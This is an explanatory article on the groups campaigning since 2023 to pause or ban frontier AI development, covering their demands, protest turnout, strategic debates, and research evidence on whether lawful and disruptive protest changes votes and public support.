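# Protest campaigns to halt AI development, and whether their members should be excluded from AI work

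## Who is campaigning to halt AI development, and what do they want?

Since 2023, small activist groups have campaigned for governments to halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They march, picket company offices and lobby legislators, and a few of their members have deliberately broken the law. They target the companies that train frontier AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several leading campaigners (a campaigner here is anyone who organises or joins the protests) came from the AI safety field, which consists of the researchers, policy staff, funders and forums that work on preventing catastrophic harm from AI, inside and outside the companies. Much of the field's money and many of its staff come from effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning. Because of these ties, the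 protests have also started an argument within the field about exclusion, which means refusing someone a role, job, grant, or place at an event or in a forum because of their conduct or associations.

Most of the founders fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that companies are racing to build it before anyone knows how to control it. In the notice for a small London protest, PauseAI complained that developers have only "vague fine-tuning" (adjusting a finished model with further training) when they need a detailed science of control. On this argument, a system that outthinks its makers and pursues goals they never intended could permanently take power from people or kill them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom PauseAI (2026) quoted in a press release, said most experts put the chance of human extinction from superintelligence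 between 10% and 50%. This is Russell's reading of expert opinion, and nobody has a tested method for estimating such probabilities. People outside the protest campaigns also worry about extinction. The campaign page Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* reproduces a September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic and puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

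### Pause, freeze and ban

The idea of a pause reached the public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a halt to giant AI experiments. According to Shaastra's *Pause you leap*, more than 30,000 people signed it. The groups that formed afterwards have used three words for their demands, which differ mainly in what would end the halt.

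A pause is a temporary halt until certain conditions hold. PauseAI (2024) published the most exact version in October of that year. It covers any developer of a general-purpose system that exceeds any of three limits: 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or the abilities expected of the system going beyond those of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, are exempt. The proposal doesn't require an accident or warning sign first. Since every leading model surpassed GPT-4 long ago, the proposal as drafted would stop all of their successors.

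PauseAI wants the halt to last until developers can guarantee safety and the technology is under democratic control. If aligning AI with human intentions proves impossible, it wants the halt to be permanent. To enforce this, it proposes a treaty among all UN member states and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would approve large training runs in advance, and inspectors would track specialised chips, visit data centres and reward whistleblowers.

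PauseAI has changed its position on who should pause first. The 2024 text urged individual countries, and California in particular, to act immediately, while granting that none could sustain a pause alone for long. By mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, described the demand as a binding international treaty and "never a unilateral pause". PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also includes a route through the supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used in training, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so a stoppage at any one of the three would halt the whole industry.

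Irreplaceable calls the halt it wants a "freeze", a term borrowed from the nuclear freeze movement that filled New York's Central Park in June 1982. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported that the freeze is meant to give the public and Congress time to write guardrails for how companies develop and use AI. Legislation would therefore end a freeze whether or not anyone had solved the control problem. Under PauseAI's terms, a law alone would not be enough to end a halt.

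Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. The difference between this and PauseAI's pause is smaller than it sounds, because a pause that waits for a guarantee of safety could last forever. Politicians have also combined the two. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced development.

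### The groups

PauseAI is the oldest of the protest groups. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started it in 2023 on a chat server. It is now a federation of more than fifteen national groups. Meindertsma sits on the board, and the chief executive is Maxime Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years. National chapters run their own campaigns, but the central organisation can withdraw a chapter's right to use the PauseAI name.

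PauseAI has strict rules on tactics. It advertised its February 2026 demonstration in Brussels as peaceful, lawful and authorised by the police, and referred participants to a code of conduct. It defines violence more broadly than usual, counting damage to property as well as harm to people. According to da Rui and Fournes, it will publicly disown anyone who advocates violence.

PauseAI has done this on very little money. Da Rui and Fournes put its total spending since 2023 at under $600,000 and warned that funds would last only until October 2026. They wrote that it would need $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to grow as planned. Because they were appealing to donors, their account of PauseAI's achievements needs some discounting, but they seem unlikely to have invented a small budget. PauseAI was still marching in late November, after the money was due to run out.

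PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist with a background in effective altruism. Da Rui and Fournes stress that its leadership and approach are not theirs, but it shares their demand for a pause and their commitment to stay within the law.

That commitment produced the movement's main split. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to take illegal direct action. PauseAI US refused, so in 2024 the two founded Stop AI, which grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people in every area). This is the PauseAI side's account, as reported in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* from November 2025. Stop AI took up civil disobedience, which means openly and nonviolently breaking the law on grounds of conscience to change a law or policy. Its members have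 blockaded OpenAI's doors, and Reichstadter has gone on hunger strike. After Stop AI denounced one of its own senior members over alleged statements "renouncing nonviolence", PauseAI US said in Transformer that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded.

Moderate groups have a practical reason to care what a movement's more extreme groups do, because those groups can raise or lower support for the moderates. Scholars of protest call this the radical flank effect. Da Rui and Fournes seem to expect it to work in both directions. They include radical activists, who widen the range of respectable opinion, among the roles a movement needs. They also warn that violent or illegal factions could attach themselves to PauseAI and destroy its legitimacy.

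ControlAI wants governments to prevent superintelligence, but it does not organise demonstrations. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup that Connor Leahy runs. It relies mostly on expertise and access to decision-makers (the "inside game") rather than public pressure (the "outside game"). Its best-known success is a statement on extinction risk that British MPs and Lords signed. It has also used spectacle, flying a blimp in 2023 over the AI Safety Summit, the British government's first international meeting on the subject. That autumn it also promoted a YouGov poll in which, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), 60% of British respondents backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

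The newer groups are more varied. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, launched Evitable in late 2025 to "inform and organize the public" about society-wide risks from AI. Stop the AI Race holds rallies in San Francisco and has joined Irreplaceable's national campaign. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. They want citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary members of the public deliberate, to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops. On its website, *Let People Control AI*, the group calls itself non-violent and asks for donations.

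Irreplaceable, the newest of these groups, launched in August 2026. KQED describes its founders as climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, which makes it the first with roots mostly outside the AI safety field and support from established American institutions. Its tactics so far are a petition and a national walkout. Funding totals for the groups other than PauseAI are hard to find, which makes it difficult to judge how independent or durable they are.

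### Turnout

PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, drew a handful of people. The first in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office, drew only the organiser, Alistair Stewart, and Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK and described the protest in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Small pickets followed all summer. PauseAI's calendar lists protests in Parliament Square and at a Melbourne talk by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in June, then at the British government's Office for AI, then at the Foreign Office in July.

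*Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced that the organisers would hold events in seven places across six countries on October 21, 2023. Another picket followed at Bletchley Park on November 1, when the summit opened there, but turnout at the protests stayed very low. The event page for the Westminster protest at which PauseAI complained of "vague fine-tuning" records ten people, and even in the summer of 2025 a London protest attracted only a few dozen.

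Turnout at AI protests first jumped on February 28, 2026, when PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross, past Meta and Google DeepMind. It ended with an assembly where strangers discussed their fears about AI in small groups. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day. PauseAI claimed "more than 300" in its press release. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands", but no one else did. About 300 is the most credible figure, because a reporter and an organiser with reason to round up both arrived at it. Earlier protests had been so small that this was enough for PauseAI to call the march the largest AI safety protest ever held.

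The next protest was in San Francisco on Saturday, July 11, when hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They carried large banners reading "Pause AI" and "Stop the AI Race". *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) includes photographs of the march.

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Volunteers organised an emergency protest. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiled one of them, an astrophysics student who had put a degree on hold for PauseAI. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the British campaign within days, though signing up takes much less effort than attending a protest. On September 17, two days after PauseAI UK demonstrated at Downing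 Street, a Stop the AI Race rally at Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco, drew about two dozen people, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026).

On October 20, Irreplaceable's walkout reached 50 American cities and college campuses, more than any earlier action, yet KQED counted only about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's office. Hundreds had marched in the same city in July, so this was a poor turnout, even for a Tuesday. The number of locations shows how far the organisers' network extends, but without a national total it is hard to tell how many people walked out.

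London then had two marches in a fortnight. PauseAI led the first on November 21, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026), a report by Turkey's state news agency, put attendance in the hundreds and described placards, including one calling AI the stupidest way to die. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), a short item on a little-known AI news site, gives a figure of around 1,000, but the agency's "hundreds" is safer. Pull the Plug organised the second march, on December 5. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026), a Socialist Worker article based on street interviews, also puts attendance in the hundreds.

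Attendance at lawful protests grew from two people to several hundred in three and a half years, with most of that growth in early 2026. The largest protests since then have still drawn hundreds of people, while London regularly has marches many times that size.

### Wider coalitions, wider demands

Attendance jumped when PauseAI began marching with other groups. At the February march, its leaders spoke about extinction, while one guest speaker, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Illustrators in the crowd were angry that companies had trained models on their work. Transformer found that many attendees brought up data centres and water. This fits the march's backing from Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres across Britain the same weekend. Lurken argued that campaigners do not have to choose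 between present harms and possible catastrophe.

The coalition is broader still in the United States, where Irreplaceable's partners include National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March, Public Citizen and Food & Water Watch, alongside Evitable and Stop the AI Race. Its appeal covers careers, backyards and privacy as well as human survival. Signs at OpenAI's office in October included "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

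By the December march in London, the newer concerns had largely taken over. Thirty-five people came by coach from north Devon to oppose a data centre the company XLinks plans near Great Torrington. A farmer and local councillor told Royle that it would need billions of litres of water in a very dry year; XLinks says its closed-loop cooling would not drain local supplies. Campaigners from Brick Lane in east London objected to a data centre on the site of an old brewery, in a borough short of housing, and a student talked about graduating into unemployment. Pull The Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, offered blocs for climate, trade union, student, anti-racist and LGBTQ+ marchers. It called for regulation and democratic oversight of AI, but not for a halt to frontier training.

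These goals are different, and achieving one may not advance another. If the planning authority rejected the Great Torrington project, the Devon campaigners would have what they wanted, but AI companies could still train frontier models elsewhere. PauseAI's leaders know this, and da Rui and Fournes list drifting off-mission and looking like Luddites among the ways their movement could fail. When Transformer called the groups "anti-AI", PauseAI members objected that many of them like technology and some work on it. Yet PauseAI has also broadened its appeal, with a 2026 campaign that uses people's fear of losing their jobs to start conversations about extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of those who join there care much less about extinction than about other grievances with AI. The chapter still keeps extinction at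 the centre of its message to politicians and journalists.

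## How is protest supposed to slow AI development, and why do critics doubt it?

PauseAI's organisers expect a march of 300 people to slow AI development indirectly, not to stop a training run itself. Campaigners differ about how this would happen, and often combine several theories. A protest could lead to a law, help bring about a treaty, make people ashamed to work for AI companies, or cause a company to lose time or money. Each of these routes can fail at a different point.

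### Four routes from a protest to a slowdown

Protest is meant to lead to legislation by mobilising people who are already worried about AI. When a protest gets into the news, some of them see that they are not alone, and a few join. Organisers then turn them into active constituents who write letters, ask for meetings and consider the politician's answer when they next vote. A legislator who privately agrees can then act at less political risk. PauseAI's leaders say they saw the need for this pressure in Brussels in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

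*One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) describes two ways the group might succeed. It could become a special-interest lobby like America's sugar growers, with 10,000 dedicated volunteers pestering every MP who deals with AI. Or its protests could keep doubling in size every seven months until a serious but survivable AI accident frightens the public. A million people would then march on Westminster, and the prime minister would open talks on a global pause.

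Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker who has organised protests himself, replied that, at that rate of doubling, a crowd of 300 in early 2026 would become about 10,000 by early 2029. That is a hundredth of the million, so the accident would have to bring in the rest. He put the chance of the growth continuing at 50%, of the accident at 10% and of the government responding at 10%, for a combined chance of 0.5%. Miller objected that a government is far more likely to respond once an accident has happened, and put the chance of the accident at 30%. With Trazzi's 50% for growth and an assumed 50% for the government's response, the combined chance would be 7.5%.

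Neither estimate rests on much evidence. Miller conceded that nobody should take the seven-month figure literally, and turnout since then has neither confirmed the trend nor ruled it out. The trend implied more than 700 people at November's march, where reporters saw "hundreds". Miller counted perhaps 100 volunteers who reliably turn up and, assuming current staff and funding, gave PauseAI UK a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms the economy.

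The weakest step on this route is turning concern into votes. People tell pollsters they want AI to slow down, but in a 2025 poll cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. A politician gains little by fighting a rich industry over an issue that voters rank last. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), a pro-AI network of super PACs, which can raise unlimited money for American elections, launched with more than $100 million.

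PauseAI wants an international treaty because it thinks national laws would not be enough when companies and governments all fear losing the race to someone who carries on. Under its plan, a few governments facing pressure at home would call a summit, and others would join later. It cites as precedents the treaties that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Its leaders admit that earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, came about without mass public support, but they think AI needs it because the incentives to keep going are much stronger.

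The hard part of an international halt is getting the United States and China to prefer a halt they can verify to a lead they might win. Marches in London put no pressure on Beijing, and in mid-2026 PauseAI still had no organised presence in Asia. Transformer thought a treaty looked "relatively unattainable", given the damage to American soft power and the money AI companies can spend. *Go Mobilize*, a study of the protests against genetically modified crops, points out that European governments could set their own crop policy without a treaty, and that the US could impose a temporary moratorium on AI alone through its control of hardware. Campaigners may therefore need only Washington's agreement at first.

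Campaigners put moral pressure on people who build AI, or might do so, by telling them the work is wrong. If enough of them come to believe it, or start to dread saying where they work, some will leave, some graduates will go elsewhere, and the companies will slow down. One participant in the discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* (2026) thought a lasting shutdown would almost certainly require AI research to become taboo.

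Campaigners disagree about how to apply this pressure. PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US in a dispute mainly over Elmore's public condemnation of individuals. PauseAI said, "We do not make humans the problem. The problem is their actions." Several readers found this absurd, since communities have always held people to account by judging their character.

With either style, a company can probably replace most of the staff who leave because of protests, since frontier AI jobs pay very well. The first employees persuaded by a moral argument are also likely to be those who already worry about safety, and losing them may make a company less careful without slowing it down. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic mainly brought PauseAI recruits, which helps with legislation.

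Campaigners can also try to hurt a company directly by disrupting its work, raising its security bills, generating bad press or driving away customers. Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week in 2025, told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that protesters have to apply pressure by coming every day and "actually being annoying". PauseAI's lawful version of this approach is to lobby the few firms that supply AI chips. Local opponents of data centres probably have more power to delay AI development than either Trazzi's kind of protest or PauseAI's lobbying. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) puts their number at more than 800 community groups in 49 American states, over twice as many as at the start of the year.

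Protesters have trouble causing disruption on a large enough scale. Blocking an office door doesn't interrupt a training run in another state, and a company that loses one building site can look for another. The disruption has to cost the company more than it expects to gain by carrying on, which for a firm racing to build superintelligence is a very large sum. Transformer argued that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large companies. Winning them over brings a campaign back to persuading large numbers of people.

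### The case for the outside game

Elmore made the fullest early argument for protest in 2023. She said the AI safety field was using only half of its available methods. Its members wrote papers, advised officials and took jobs at AI companies, partly because the public would once have dismissed extinction risk as science fiction. ChatGPT made the public more receptive, and in an August 2023 poll, 76% of American adults said they worried about extinction from AI. Elmore argued that advocacy took few resources, could start at once and could use people with no talent for technical research.

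She also thought it would help the insiders. A company facing angry voters has a reason to let outside evaluators test its models, and strict regulation looks moderate beside a demand to stop. Even routine procedure could slow development. American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete a full environmental assessment, which is most of the time left for anyone who expects superintelligence within five years.

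In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore later rejected the idea that the campaign fails unless it wins a full international pause. She called it "a strategy that works at all doses", because even a small shift in opinion makes other safety measures easier to pass. Her claim is plausible, but it makes the strategy harder to prove wrong. One reader asked what the smaller wins had been and what they had cost, which a sceptical donor would need to know.

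Publicity is no longer a neglected part of the outside game. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described safety groups turning to YouTube after a decade in which wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits. One video collaboration that ControlAI paid for drew 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 for everything on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. Miller cites this activity as a reason for PauseAI UK not to specialise in persuading the public.

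*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) says that almost no major AI safety organisation has done any coalition-building or activism, and PauseAI's tiny budget is consistent with this. An extra organiser may well achieve more than an extra video, then, but neglect only makes an approach promising if the approach works.

The other main argument concerns the slogan, since a mass campaign has room for only a few words. Elmore thought "align AI" was too hard to explain and "regulate AI" too easy to twist, since regulation can mean almost anything. "Pause AI" is a single demand, and it puts the burden on companies to prove that their product is safe. Miller regards the name as a safeguard, because campaigners are always tempted to soften a demand for short-term gain and a group called PauseAI can't easily stop asking for a pause.

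That is true of PauseAI, but its name doesn't commit allies such as Pull the Plug, whose December march didn't call for a halt. The policy behind a slogan also goes out of date. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow according to ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026), is the best-known critic of movement-building in AI safety. He argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a training limit of 10^25 operations, would be basically unworkable today. PauseAI's 2024 proposal uses both. Supporters tend to treat a change of demand as a betrayal, so a movement can get stuck with an old one.

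Some critics would prefer a conditional halt. Developers would continue until a model failed a danger test, for example by showing that it could copy itself and survive without human help, and would then stop until they could show it was safe. This would give researchers more time with powerful models, and fewer people would object because nobody would have to stop yet. But someone would have to design a test that catches the danger in time, and the proposal is hard to reduce to a protest slogan.

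### Objections and replies

Unlike climate protesters, AI protesters can't point to a scientific consensus. One critic compared blockading an AI company to staging an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century. PauseAI answers that 86% of AI researchers believe the control problem is real and important. This is a weak answer, because a researcher can believe this and still want to keep building AI.

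The better reply is that if researchers will only agree once something terrible has happened, waiting for agreement means acting too late. The writer Erik Hoel, whom Transformer quotes, argued that activism was the correct response to climate change in 1970, long before anyone had a full plan for solving it. The objection still means that protesters can honestly call the danger serious and unresolved, but not settled science.

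Some also fear that protest will make AI safety look partisan or cranky. Elmore considered politicisation the biggest risk of advocacy. She imagined Donald Trump announcing that he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents turning against the idea overnight. But she argued that AI would become political whatever campaigners did, and that a mixed coalition offered the best protection. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in America and that AI campaigners had to avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

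Leicht also worries that donor-funded protest can look manufactured. In 2025 the US Senate rejected a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, with 99 senators voting against it. Leicht gives much of the credit to popular opposition that looked spontaneous, voiced by figures on the right such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If AI safety donors had already been building a movement on the right, the moratorium's supporters could have blamed them for the angry calls. Politicians care about 5,000 protesters mainly as a sign of what millions of others think, and protest is a less convincing sign if donors paid for it. This is a strong argument against donors creating grassroots groups, but a weaker one against PauseAI, a volunteer network that has been close to running out of money. The argument would apply more to PauseAI if its fundraising succeeded.

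The dispute over coalitions is about whether a large movement can stay accurate. Richard Ngo, who disclosed that he worked at OpenAI at the time, gave the best-known warning in 2023, when he described two possible futures. In one, AI safety becomes the community that understands the latest models best. Talented researchers join out of curiosity, and when the public demands regulation, competent people are ready to write and administer it. In the other, AI safety comes to resemble environmentalism, reaching more people but tending to drive away those who know most. Activists exaggerate the dangers of current models and oppose useful safety research, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power, and the laws they win are full of loopholes.

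Ngo admitted that both pictures were caricatures, and asked advocates to look after their culture rather than stop campaigning. One reader pointed out that the caricatures could be reversed, with a technically brilliant community making slow progress and failing while a mass movement won legislation and billions for clean technology. Ngo also criticised the inside game. In a survey of 17 experts that Transformer describes, Ngo said the field relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals at the expense of its public image.

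In response to the worry about accuracy, Miller argues that protests will stay small if people only join those where everyone is well informed and agrees with them. Miller grants that a big movement that misunderstood the problem would eventually do harm, but thinks a pause is a simple enough target for people with different grievances to share. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First went further in Transformer, arguing that only jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will bring hundreds of people onto the street. Since extinction is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns, it may get into legislation only if it is combined with other issues.

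Leicht prefers groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse images. A group like that can't drift far, and its mistakes don't reflect on AI safety as a whole. At London's December march, concerns about water and housing had largely displaced superintelligence, which suggests that Leicht is right about drift, but it doesn't show that a movement that hadn't drifted would have achieved more.

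Insiders also fear that they will lose access to companies if others protest. One reader asked Elmore whether Microsoft executives would still have signed the 2023 statement that AI could cause extinction if marches had started six months earlier. Critics add that companies under public pressure will favour safety work that looks good over technical work that few outsiders can follow. Elmore answered with an example from animal welfare, where one charity welcomes the meat company Tyson's investment in lab-grown meat while another campaigns against Tyson. By 2025 she was less patient, and in a later post she attributed most of the resistance to people protecting their standing with the industry.

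Insiders have also achieved less through their access than they hoped. They helped shape President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act, but Transformer notes that Trump rescinded the order and that the EU moved to weaken and delay the Act.

How radical groups affect moderate ones depends largely on whether politicians can tell them apart. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderates, but only when people see them as clearly separate. AI safety organisations often share donors, which makes them harder to separate. Even well-informed observers confuse the groups, and a senator's aide is unlikely to check as carefully as they do. One reader who had criticised PauseAI in a comment on Elmore's post withdrew the complaint on learning that Stop AI had carried out the disruption.

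The last common objection is that if one country stops, others will take the lead. PauseAI's leaders respond that they are demanding a treaty. They also argue that talk of a race is partly self-fulfilling, because American hawks who cite China give China a reason to speed up. They point to Chinese scientists who have signed warnings about catastrophic risk, but acknowledge reports that Beijing plans $295 billion of data centres.

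This answers the objection to seeking a treaty, but not to moral pressure or direct disruption. Those tactics slow whichever company the protesters can reach, usually one in San Francisco or London, but not its competitors. A successful blockade of OpenAI would be a unilateral pause on a very small scale, and could give the lead to a less careful developer.

Even a global halt could be followed by a sudden leap in AI capabilities if chips and training methods kept improving while large training runs stopped. Specialists call this hardware overhang. Elmore took the risk seriously and suggested that regulators could raise the permitted computing power in small, scheduled steps.

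### How good do the odds have to be?

A small example shows what these disputes are worth. All the numbers are invented. Suppose an AI safety law has a 10% chance of passing if nobody campaigns for it. A campaign raises the chance to 12% if the public receives it well, and lowers it to 9% if it backfires. Call the probability of a good reception p. With the campaign, the law's average chance in per cent is

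12p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 3p

This is above 10 only if p is greater than one third. So the campaign can be worth running even if it is more likely to backfire than to succeed, because success gains two points and backfiring loses one. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

Changing those numbers to reflect the objections moves the threshold a long way. Each row below changes one number and keeps the others at their original values.

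| Disputed claim | Invented change | Good reception needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 33% |
| A backfire makes AI safety a partisan issue for years | Chance after a backfire falls from 9% to 6% | 67% |
| Insiders lose access even if the public likes the campaign | Chance after a good reception falls from 12% to 11% | 50% |
| Moderate groups look more reasonable beside protesters | Chance after a good reception rises from 12% to 13% | 25% |
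| AI becomes partisan whether or not anyone protests | Chance without a campaign falls from 10% to 9.5% | 17% |

Two people could therefore agree that a campaign has a 40% chance of being well received and still disagree about whether to run it. Someone who shares Elmore's view that politicisation is coming anyway would go ahead, while someone who expects a backfire to damage AI policy for years would not. Studies of earlier movements can help estimate the chance of a good reception, but they are less useful for estimating how long the damage would last.

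The example also assumes that only the law matters. *The International PauseAI Protest* (2023) separates the value of a pause from the value of calling for one. A demand for a pause might push companies to try harder on safety, or turn them against the whole subject, whether or not a pause itself would be wise.

Laws also differ in how much good they do. Suppose compromises within a broad coalition leave its law only 80% as useful as the one insiders would have written. A 12% chance of that law is worth as much as a 9.6% chance of the insiders' law, which is less than the 10% chance they started with. The campaign would then do harm on average even if the public was certain to like it. If pressure instead made the law 25% more useful, the campaign would do good on average even after a backfire, because a 9% chance of the stronger law is worth as much as an 11.25% chance of the original.

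## What does research on other movements show about whether protest works?

Lawful protests have changed how people vote and how politicians behave, at least when the movements behind them were far larger than the AI campaigns. This is hard to prove, because people protest most where opinion is already moving their way. If a town holds a big rally and then votes for the protesters' side, the rally may have changed minds, or the town may already have agreed with the protesters.

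### Protests and votes

*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain to separate these two explanations. On April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing American tax returns, the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held more than 500 rallies. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. Rain keeps some people at home, and once researchers allow for how often each place gets rain in April, whether it rains there on one particular day is more or less chance. They can therefore fairly compare districts where it rained with similar districts that stayed dry.

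Districts that stayed dry on the day of the rallies moved further to the right. By the main estimate, an extra 0.1% of the population attending a rally raised the Republican share of the vote by 1.9 percentage points in the 2010 midterm elections. Members of Congress voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts, and Democrats whose districts had stayed dry were more likely to retire. As a check, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none gave an effect as large.

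The 1.9-point figure depends on the assumption that rain mattered only by shrinking the crowd. But rain can also cut speeches short and spoil television coverage, so the evidence that the rallies mattered is stronger than the evidence for the size of each extra protester's effect.

Madestam and colleagues doubt that the rallies worked mainly by showing politicians what voters wanted. A crowd that is small because of the weather isn't evidence of local opinion, and the effect on politicians didn't fade as they got better information. More likely, people met at the rallies, formed local groups and went on recruiting. This counts against Leicht's view that politicians care about protesters mainly as a sign of what millions of others think, and supports organisers who treat a march as a way to find volunteers.

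The political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) studied whether protesters' tactics affected voting in the 1960s. He compared American counties within 100 miles of Black-led protests with similar counties that had none nearby. In counties that were 90% white, nonviolent protests raised the vote for the Democrats, by then the party of civil rights, by about 1.6 percentage points. Violent protests lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

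Wasow also used rain to study the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. He estimated that they reduced the Democrats' vote share in heavily white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. In simulations of that year's presidential election without the violence, the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon about three times in four.

Violent protest lost votes, but it drew the most coverage. According to The World's *The power of protest* (2020), Wasow found that The New York Times gave almost three times as much coverage to protests where both police and protesters were violent as to peaceful ones.

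The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these results directly to the present, because racial politics have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones. He and two colleagues had found that violent protest in Los Angeles moved some voters to the left on education ballot measures, so violence doesn't always backfire at the polls. But in an international comparison, Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of violent ones. Most of those campaigns were trying to topple a government or expel an occupier, a very different goal from regulating an industry.

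### Support for protesters and support for their cause

Experiments give researchers more control than studies of elections do, but they measure what people say in a survey shortly after learning about a protest. The best-known are the six in *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020). Three were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. According to the psychology site Psyciencia, the six experiments had 3,399 participants in total. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion, and the extreme tactics included blocking highways and vandalising property.

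In all six experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, people gave less support to movements that used more extreme tactics. In five, they also supported the movement's central cause less, largely regardless of their politics. The researchers concluded that people who thought a protest was immoral felt less connected to the protesters, so they identified with them less and supported them less.

Later studies of climate protest agree that disruptive tactics reduce support for the protesters, but disagree about whether they also harm the cause. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that actions such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure reduced support for both the activists and policies such as a carbon tax, with larger drops for more extreme actions. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025)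 describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 and 511 participants, in which people also turned against disruptive activists. But in the second experiment, extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act than moderate protests did. Because the samples were small, this result is a reason to doubt that backlash always spreads to the cause, but not good evidence that disruption helps it.

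Experiments also give everyone the same amount of exposure. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that radical protests reach many more people in real life, so they can do more good in total even if they persuade a smaller share of those who see them. Suppose a march reaches 100,000 people and persuades 2% of them, while a road blockade reaches 500,000 and persuades 1%. The march wins 2,000 supporters and the blockade wins 5,000. But if the blockade instead puts off 1% of its audience, it loses 5,000 supporters, and wider coverage increases the loss.

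Comparing extreme tactics with moderate ones can't show which of these is happening. The preprint compared extreme tactics with a control condition and found a loss, so Ozden's argument holds only if publicity has some other benefit, such as moving an issue up the political agenda.

### The radical flank effect

A protest that makes its organisers unpopular might still help more moderate groups by making them look reasonable. This is the positive form of the radical flank effect. In the negative form, the public blames the whole movement for what its radicals do.

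The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" after studying donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). Moderate organisations received more money from white donors when radical activity was at its height. Haines used "radical" in a relative sense, and counted Martin Luther King's own organisation among the radicals. The timing doesn't establish that radical activity caused the increase, because a group may turn to radical tactics to stand out when moderates are already gaining support.

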